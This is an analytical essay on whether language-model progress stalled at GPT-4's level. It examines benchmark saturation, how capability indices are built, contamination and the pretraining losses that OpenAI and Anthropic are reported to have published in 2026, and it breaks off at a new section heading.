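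Converting the scores to log-odds makes the slowdown after GPT-3 look worse, because the gain in log-odds falls by half. But the size of the first gain depends heavily on GPT-2's score, which was only a little better than chance, and log-odds magnify small differences near the bottom of a test as well as near the top. If GPT-2 had scored 30 per cent instead of 32.4, the first gain would be 2.17 instead of 1.75.

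### Marcus's case for diminishing returns

In April 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus plotted its MMLU score after those of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The chart showed two huge jumps, then very little improvement in the 13 months after GPT-4's release.

He acknowledged that progress might look flat because of what statisticians call restriction of range, because a model that scores 85 per cent cannot gain another 30 points. He added that the practical ceiling might be only 95 per cent, because many benchmarks contain flawed questions. His gut feeling was that models had not reached MMLU's real ceiling, but he looked for a test that would avoid this problem.

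He chose Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. He thought that bright people could probably get 90 per cent or more, and the models were nowhere near that. Here too, scores rose a lot from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, but only modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. A ceiling can't explain the smaller gain, because the models still had plenty of room to improve. Marcus also pointed to the five to seven models that had matched GPT-4 without clearly beating it. He called the evidence tentative, but wrote that the wall he had warned of in 2022 "may finally be approaching".

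Marcus's argument was partly a reply to Ethan Mollick, who had written that the abilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus correctly objected that the study Mollick cited had instead measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That compute can keep falling even if the best models stop improving.

Other tests support Marcus's description of that year. Epoch AI puts the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo only two points above the original GPT-4 on the ECI. On a set of practice problems for the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the original scored 1 per cent and the Turbo version 7 per cent, so this test also left plenty of room for improvement.

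Marcus's argument failed as a forecast within months. OpenAI's o1 scored 73 per cent on the same contest problems in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored about 90 per cent in August 2025. All the models Marcus compared were released before the first reasoning models, so at most he had found a plateau in the older kind of model.

MMLU scores alone cannot show how much models improved after GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 scored 93 per cent in 2025, 6.6 points more than GPT-4. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, that is a gain of 0.77 in log-odds, nearly as much as from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. If the practical ceiling is 95 per cent, as Marcus suggested it may be, the gain is 1.56, about twice as much. Near the top of a test, even slight uncertainty about how many questions are flawed makes estimates of progress very uncertain.

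### How many tests are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic study of this problem in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models are near the ceiling. They call it stagnated when the scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models but those models are not near the ceiling.

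If the natural plateau hypothesis is right and models have reached a real limit on what they can do, benchmarks would show stagnation, with the best models' scores close together and no longer rising, well below the maximum.

Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the top five models' scores are by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error in that gap. They call the result *R* and compute an index, exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. The gap is 1 point and its estimated error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

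The study applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which came from 61 reports by major developers. A group of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and how its questions were written. The study then compared 14 properties with the degree of saturation. Saturation was high or very high, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

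Several common ways of protecting a test made little difference:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Form of the answer | 28 with fixed choices, 31 with free answers | No meaningful difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
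| Known flaws | 40 with, 20 without | Flawed tests more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

Tests written by experts were less prone to saturation than others of a similar age. Overall, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, though the difference was not statistically significant. The result on secret questions is also weak, because it rests on four private tests. It does not contradict the finding that open models lag further behind on private tests, because that finding concerns the gap between two groups of models, not ties among the leaders.

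The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it measures only how close together the leading models are. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks more like stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have plenty of room for higher scores.

The other weakness is the estimate of error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as only 22. If all 500 counted, the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which they would label low. A gap of five questions in 500 could still easily be chance, so the test is saturated by their definition either way. But the headline figure of nearly half depends on this choice. When they counted every question in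 full, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 per cent kept the same label. The formula also helps explain why large tests seem less saturated, because more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower index.

### Ties that hide differences

Models with nearly the same score on one test can be far apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects scores for 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, where they answer graduate-level science questions. The five best models on the programming test scored within 1.3 points of each other, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points.

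This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because choosing the five models with the highest programming scores guarantees that those scores will be close. In the snapshot that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond were also within 4.8 points of each other. Still, someone who looked only at the programming test would have thought five rather different models were equally good.

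The highest achievable score on the programming test may also have been lower than it seemed. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI examined problems that models often failed on SWE-bench Verified and found that the automatic checks rejected many correct solutions. Models' scores could then stop rising because the remaining problems were faulty.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested more directly whether models that get the same questions right still differ in ability. It used questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. For each newer model, the study kept only the correct answers to these questions, with the full record of the model's work, so the models' scores were identical.

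A language model then compared these records in pairs and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used its judgments to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions. The squared error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every new model was as able as the average older one, so the records contained information about ability that was missing from the scores. Neither simple features, such as answer length, nor judgments of single records predicted ability reliably.

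The method worked well for the 16 models of late 2025 and early 2026 but not always for earlier ones. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten half-year periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked in a way that was new to the judge. This matters because anyone deciding whether a plateau has ended would want to recognise a new kind of model.

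### Limits that depend on compute

Even below a test's maximum score, the best models trained with similar compute may score about the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines about 5,000 existing model evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed. This practical limit follows an S-shaped curve on each benchmark when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

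With 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, slightly more than Mixtral used, the limit is 83 per cent on an instruction-following test, 54 per cent on the hardest MATH problems and 42 per cent on GPQA. The limit rises with compute, which supports the explanation that rival models scored close together because they were trained with similar amounts of compute.

Better methods raised the limit on some benchmarks but barely changed it on others. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one group of models still described those released in the next few months, but in mathematics newer models kept beating the old limit. By the end of the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94 per cent on the hard MATH problems but only 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that still depends heavily on knowledge. A chart would therefore have shown small models nearing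 the maximum score in mathematics but still well below it on MMLU-Pro.

### Tests that are too hard

The opposite problem occurs when a test is so hard that weak models score close to zero. Real progress then doesn't change the score, and once models are good enough to answer some of the questions, they seem to improve all at once. Marcus noted in 2024 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score practically zero on some newer tests, even though he knew GPT-3 was far better.

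The three mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data cover different levels of difficulty. GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren, the practice AIME problems are much harder, and most of FrontierMath's problems are difficult even for professional mathematicians. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores come from a 2025 edition of the index and differ slightly from those in newer editions.

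| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Practice AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 115.6 | 82% | 3% | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 scores near the top on GSM8K and at the bottom on the AIME problems. Someone in 2023 might have concluded from GSM8K alone that mathematics was nearly solved, or from the AIME problems alone that models had learned no mathematics. GPT-4 did no better on the AIME problems than Llama 3.1-8B, although it is ten points ahead on the index. o3-mini leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about the same margin on the index, but it scored 77 per cent on the AIME problems, compared with 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

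A hard test can therefore make steady progress look like a plateau at low scores, followed by a breakthrough. Some of the sudden rise in mathematics scores came from a new kind of training, but part of it came from how difficult this test's questions happened to be.

Tests also differ in the range of ability they cover. Epoch AI points out that a test with a steep curve soon saturates, because a small increase in ability takes models from low scores to high ones. A test with a shallower curve distinguishes models over a wider range, but it needs questions of very different difficulty.

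### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. It raises scores without a matching rise in ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite research that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and another study in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of test questions suspiciously well.

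Contamination can also make models look closer together. Suppose a weaker model can solve 70 per cent of a test's questions without having seen the answers, and a stronger one can solve 90 per cent. If both have memorised the answers to the same random half of the test, the weaker one scores 50 + 35 = 85 per cent and the stronger one 50 + 45 = 95 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. In general, if both memorise a random fraction *m* of the answers, the gap shrinks to 1 − *m* times its true size. Both scores are also closer to 100 per cent, so later progress will look smaller than it is.

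Training a model for a particular kind of test has a similar effect, even when no questions have leaked. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and the older, much larger Falcon-40B have almost the same score on the index (104.2 and 104.4), but the Alibaba model got 66 per cent on GSM8K and Falcon got 25. Alibaba may have taught its model more mathematics, prepared it for this kind of problem, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

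Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in the February 2025 AIME. They predicted models' AIME scores from their scores on MATH-500, an older public test, and checked whether models released after the contest did better than predicted. Across 90 results, the later models did slightly better, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.15). Contamination of MATH-500 could also have raised the predictions and hidden an effect. The result is mild evidence that leaked answers don't explain the rapid progress on contest mathematics after 2024.

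### How an index joins easy and hard tests

Since each test covers only part of the range, Epoch AI built the ECI by joining many of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model *m* gets the following score on benchmark *b*:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

Here σ is the logistic curve, *C_m* is the model's ability and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α_b* describes how sharply the benchmark separates models, and is high when the questions are similar in difficulty. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

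Models that have taken more than one test make this possible. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model only a hard one, and a third model from the years between has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 73% |

If both slopes are 1, the old model is one unit below the easy test's difficulty, and the middle model is two units above it. The middle model is also two units below the hard test's difficulty, so the hard test is four units harder than the easy one. The new model is one unit above the hard test's difficulty, so it is three units better than the middle model and six units better than the old one, although the old and new models never took the same test.

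Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The method did not use release dates or training compute. The estimated ability of the leading models still rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. If ability had reached a lasting plateau, the line should have flattened.

In the 15 months after the original GPT-4, the best score among the notable models listed rose by only 0.21, at less than a third of the average rate. OpenAI's o1-mini then raised it by another 0.35 in three months.

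Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 66 per cent higher than GPT-4's on the original scale (2.65) but only 19 per cent higher on the public one (150). Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are also unreliable, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

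### Why one number describes so much

An index that gives each model a single number assumes that models better at one thing are usually better at others. This is a fair approximation for language models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain most of the differences between models. The first sum explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

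Only one other pattern stood out from random noise, and it barely did. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on a test of recognising places in photographs.

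Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which improve together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Claudiness is weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

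If there is one underlying ability, a barrier to improving it would show up on every test, and a flat index would be a reliable sign of that barrier. If abilities are separate, models could stall in one subject and keep improving in others, and the index would show only the average. Progress could also slow because developers stopped paying for data in so many subjects. Test scores look much the same whether there is one ability or many, so the general factor doesn't show that models have one ability with one natural level.

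### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

An index that ranks models correctly may still give the wrong distances between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises this objection to the ECI as well as to single benchmarks, because the distances depend largely on the choice of curve.

The data hardly constrain that choice. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did. Going from 88 to 95 per cent takes as much added ability as going from 50 to 57 if the line is straight, but more than three times as much if the curve is logistic. Two researchers with the same scores could therefore disagree about whether progress had slowed near the top of a test.

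The result also depends on the slopes. If the hard test's slope in the three-model example were 2 instead of 1, the new model would be only 1.5 units better than the middle one, instead of 3, and the result would show a slowdown instead of steady progress. With enough models, the method can estimate the slopes, but only by assuming that the curve has the same basic shape for every test.

This could affect the best-known change in the index, Epoch AI's finding that the top score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Around then, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. These tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. If the index did not fully correct for this difference, it would overstate progress after 2024 and make the year before look flatter than it was. The critic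 who suggests this calls the evidence far from conclusive, and the acceleration could be real.

The ranking of models is much more reliable than the measured distances between them. If a newer model beats GPT-4 on nearly every test, any sensible scale will place it higher. This is enough to reject the claim that models got stuck at GPT-4's level, but not to tell how fast they improved beyond it.

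### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Many people felt that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the two gains in test scores and found large improvements both times. But it had to use different tests for each step, because most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. For each step, it chose well-known tests of the time, preferring those on which the older model had struggled.

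Measuring both steps on the same test can make progress seem to slow down or speed up, depending on the test. Progress seems to have slowed sharply on MMLU, where GPT-4 gained 32.5 points over GPT-3, but o3, which came out a few months before GPT-5, gained only 6.6 over GPT-4. On the practice AIME problems, progress seems to have sped up sharply. GPT-4 scored 1 per cent, so it cannot have gained more than one point over GPT-3, while GPT-5 gained 86 points over GPT-4.

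Choosing tests that suited each period avoids these absurdities, but it also makes large gains likely, because a test becomes well known when models are bad at it and then get better. Percentage points are also a crude measure of progress. Epoch AI notes that going from 90 to 95 per cent is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55. In log-odds, the first gain is nearly four times as large as the second.

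An index that combines tests should measure progress better than separate tests do, but on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be twice GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. They suggested that people had underrated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because so many other models came out in between, or that their own estimates for the early models were unreliable because few results existed. The current public index starts in 2023, so the question mostly doesn't arise there.

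METR's time horizon measures GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale. GPT-4's 50 per cent time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The horizon doubled 5.2 times in the first 33 months and 4.6 times in the next 29, or about once every six months in both periods. Progress therefore did not slow when counted in doublings, and in minutes the second gain was about 25 times the first. Measurement cannot establish which count is right for ability in general, but neither is consistent with a plateau at GPT-4's level.

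## Did pretraining stall after GPT-4?

The first models to clearly surpass GPT-4 were reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to training done after pretraining. Gains from this later training could therefore have hidden a stall in pretraining near GPT-4's level. Outsiders could judge this only from press reports, prices and launches until November 2026, when OpenAI published figures that measure pretraining directly.

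### Orion and the talk of a wall

In November 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better at coding. But the site also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a fifth of its training.

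Bloomberg reported within days that OpenAI's rivals had similar trouble. A coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the previous Opus by less than the company had expected given its size and cost. Since three separate teams had the same difficulty at the same time, a natural barrier is a reasonable guess. But the reports relied on anonymous insiders, and people were comparing the new models with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI had increased compute 67-fold by Vladimir Nesov's estimate. A smaller increase would probably have disappointed them even if additional compute still improved models as much as before.

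Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that same week that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and everyone was now looking for the next thing. People took this seriously because he had been one of the earliest believers in scaling, though he also had his company to promote. At a conference in December, he said the reason was that computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not, since there is only one internet. Even Llama 3.1-405B had used only about 5 per cent of the effective stock of text, so that limit was still some way off.

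The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel went furthest, in his essay *AI progress has plateaued at GPT-4 level*. He took the reports about Orion to mean that the basic intelligence of language models had stopped rising. The new reasoning models did not change his mind, because they used more computation to search for an answer, and he did not count search as intelligence. This makes his claim hard to test with benchmarks, which count a right answer however the model finds it. Pretraining loss is a fairer test because it is measured without search.

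OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried it early, said that each increase of 0.5 in the version number stood for roughly ten times the pretraining compute. He found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. Marcus called it a "nothing burger". It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

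GPT-4.5's test results were better than this reception suggests. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 71 per cent on the science test GPQA, up from GPT-4o's 54, and 37 per cent on AIME mathematics problems, up from 9. It looked poor beside o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model that scored 80 and 87 per cent on the same tests. A larger pretraining run was poor value as a way to improve mathematical ability in early 2025, but GPT-4.5 still improved on GPT-4o.

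### Models had stopped growing

A simpler explanation for the lack of progress was that hardly anyone had released a model larger than GPT-4. OpenAI's models had grown from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, reportedly, about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Then the trend reversed. Epoch AI estimated in December 2024 that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, but warned that either figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

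Neither company had published the size of its model, so Epoch AI estimated the sizes from speed and price, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. GPT-4o's output cost $10 per million tokens in late 2024, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Cheaper chips and better software account for some of that difference, which is one reason the estimates are rough. Comparing total sizes also exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-4 reportedly used only part of its network for each token.

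Training compute had hardly grown either, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably trained with only slightly more than GPT-4. Without better methods or data, the same compute gives the same loss, or a slightly worse one if the model is overtrained. So several companies could have stayed near GPT-4's loss for a year or two even if nothing was blocking further progress.

This explanation doesn't apply to Orion, which was a real attempt at a bigger model. But OpenAI did not follow it up for some time, and Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. For most of the time that people argued about whether pretraining had hit a wall, OpenAI had tested the question with only one model.

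### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki considers loss the best single guide to progress because he thinks most techniques other than pretraining only make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

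The table gives approximate losses for six models. The figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. The last column converts each loss to *e*^(−loss), the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Released | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
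| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| A later model | 2026 | 0.76 | 46.8% |

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only about 0.008 from GPT-4 to o3, which came out more than two years later. Mowshowitz noted that it had still barely moved by GPT-5.2, OpenAI's last model of 2025. Progress in OpenAI's main line of models was therefore slow for almost three years on this measure, and Hoel described the company's position in 2024 correctly.

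GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss 0.034 below GPT-4's, about two fifths the size of the previous improvement. OpenAI did not build on this straight away, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

The flat stretch may also represent fewer pretraining efforts than it has points. Many observers believe that OpenAI made o1 and o3 by further training GPT-4o, or something very close to it. The three models' losses, all between 0.902 and 0.904, are consistent with this. If these observers are right, the three points reflect one pretraining effort, and their similar losses show only that OpenAI kept using the same base.

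### Seven times faster

In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses and found that the fit was best when the lines met at February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it fell by almost 0.12 in the nine months to November, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

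They fitted the steep line without the newest model on the chart, which OpenAI had not released. But the chart has only 13 points, and about half of them come from before 2026, which leaves about six to define the steep part. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

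The slope of 0.022 is an average over two quite different periods. Nearly all the fall in loss between GPT-3.5 and o3 had happened by the time GPT-4 came out. If we date GPT-3.5 to its earliest version, from March 2022, the loss fell by 0.08 in the year before GPT-4, about half the rate of 2026. If we date it to the launch of ChatGPT that November, the loss fell faster before GPT-4 than it did in 2026. Progress in 2026 was therefore much faster than during the stall, but may not have been much faster than before it.

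### Is the shape real?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

The apparent stall may be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose the newer tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens. Each token would then carry slightly more information and be harder to predict, so a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale, and much of the stall between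 the two models would disappear.

It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change of tokenizer. Either way, the change cannot explain why the loss barely moved from GPT-4o to o3, because both use the newer tokenizer.

The other worry is that the test sample is code. Developers have put more code into their training data as programming has become the main commercial use of their models. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at predicting anything else. In that case, OpenAI's chart would exaggerate the general improvement in 2026. The sample could also favour new models if OpenAI's own models wrote some of it, since later models might predict that style better.

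Together, these errors could make a fairly steady decline look like a stall followed by a rapid drop. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would hide progress in 2024, and a shift towards code would exaggerate it in 2026.

Open-weight models provide some evidence about the code problem. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used three collections of text (web, code and mixed), all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. His main result, the rate at which models improve at a fixed loss, hardly changed with the collection he used.

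This suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for other text. The result may not hold for OpenAI's models, though, because none of the 19 models was a closed OpenAI model and none dates from 2023 or 2024. Losses on individual datasets within the three collections also agreed less well, and OpenAI's chart uses only one dataset from one company. The long flat stretch after GPT-4o is probably real, but the size of the later fall is less certain.

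### Why the loss began to fall again

gw, who attributes the change to OpenAI finally fixing its pretraining, offers a timeline in support. In about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new model with the internal name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's reckoning, another five or six months then passed before the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for at least one more run on a larger scale.

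On this account, the acceleration comes mostly from a backlog of ideas and chips, so the steep fall should slow once OpenAI has used up that backlog. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The thirteen losses can't yet be used to test this explanation.

The published figures allow a rough check on how much of the fall came from compute alone. If Karpathy was right about GPT-4.5, ten times GPT-4's compute lowered the loss by 0.034. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76 takes a further fall of 0.116, or 3.4 steps of the same size. If each step took ten times the compute, the later model would have needed about 2,600 times as much as GPT-4.5. That is roughly ten times the largest training run that Villalobos and colleagues thought the world's text could support. Under a power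 law, the later steps would take even more compute.

OpenAI cannot have done this. Most of the fall must have come from better methods, better data or training data that more closely resembles the test, unless GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient and so a poor guide to what more compute can achieve. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, similarly says that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and much less from using more of it.

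Raschka was not surprised by the figures. He had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention. As an example of boring work that still brings gains, he cites deciding how much code to put in the training data. Choosing the amount well is a real improvement for a company that sells programming tools, but it could also make a model look better on OpenAI's chart than it really is. OpenAI has not published the training compute behind its models' losses, so outsiders cannot tell how much such work contributed.

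### Anthropic's losses

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own models' losses. Four days later Kaplan, its chief science officer, published a loss curve that begins with the first Claude model in 2023. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, and the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones.

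Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The slopes are more informative. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026, but the change is less pronounced than OpenAI's, partly because it didn't follow a long stall.

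This is the best evidence against a barrier in pretraining at GPT-4's level. OpenAI and Anthropic trained similar networks to predict text drawn largely from the same internet. If the data or the method had imposed a limit, Anthropic should have met it too. Anthropic may have had a shorter pause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out over eight months and all have about the same loss. But loss kept falling over the longer term.

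Anthropic did not need enormous training runs for this. According to 凤凰网, Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and close to the 2023 estimate for Gemini Ultra that Mowshowitz relayed.

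If McCandlish is right, better methods at Anthropic not only made GPT-4's level cheaper to reach but also led to much better models, with only a few times GPT-4's compute. That largely answers Thane Ruthenis, who thought the methods had mostly just lowered the cost. Nesov, too, had expected the real test of pretraining to come from runs with 250 times as much compute as GPT-4. But McCandlish did not give figures for individual models, and "most" allows for a few much larger ones.

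Kaplan's main purpose was to answer a proposal of Pachocki's. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit:

- It does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning.
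- Developers can change the number through their choice of training data or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The second problem affects the history as well as the proposal, because if a developer can shift its loss on purpose, an ordinary change in training can also shift it by accident. Mowshowitz agrees that different tokenizers and training data make the figures hard to compare, and that a measure of pretraining leaves out at least half of what matters. He still finds the release highly useful and thinks it should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

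### What the stall means for a natural level

For almost three years, OpenAI's pretraining losses looked much as the natural plateau hypothesis would predict for a barrier at GPT-4's level. They never fit a barrier at GPT-3.5's level, because the loss fell quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So the stall can support the hypothesis only if the natural level is moved up from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The way the stall ended is evidence against even that version. A limit of the technology itself should hold back every company that uses it, and getting past it should take a new kind of method. But OpenAI lowered its loss by improving pretraining rather than replacing it, and GPT-4.5 had already shown in the middle of the stall that more compute could lower the loss.

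OpenAI has not said what it changed, so the data or methods of 2026 may be new in kind. A defender of the plateau claim could then argue that GPT-4's loss was the natural level for the methods of 2023. But every set of methods reaches some level with the money available, and developers then look for better ones. The claim would no longer make GPT-4's level special, and it would give no reason to expect models to stay there for long.

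Evidence from open-weight models in 2025 and early 2026 supports the same conclusion. Ivanov found that the best of them gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as much. The other half presumably came from better base models, so pretraining was still improving these developers' models during the last year of OpenAI's stall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

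Loss and ability did not move together at OpenAI. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different capability scores, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. The steep fall in loss also has no matching jump in ability. METR sees no change of trend in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own index. In a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, three of its researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Progress in that skill could raise test scores while the loss stays flat, and a company that concentrates on pretraining instead could lower its loss without an equal jump in its scores.

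## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

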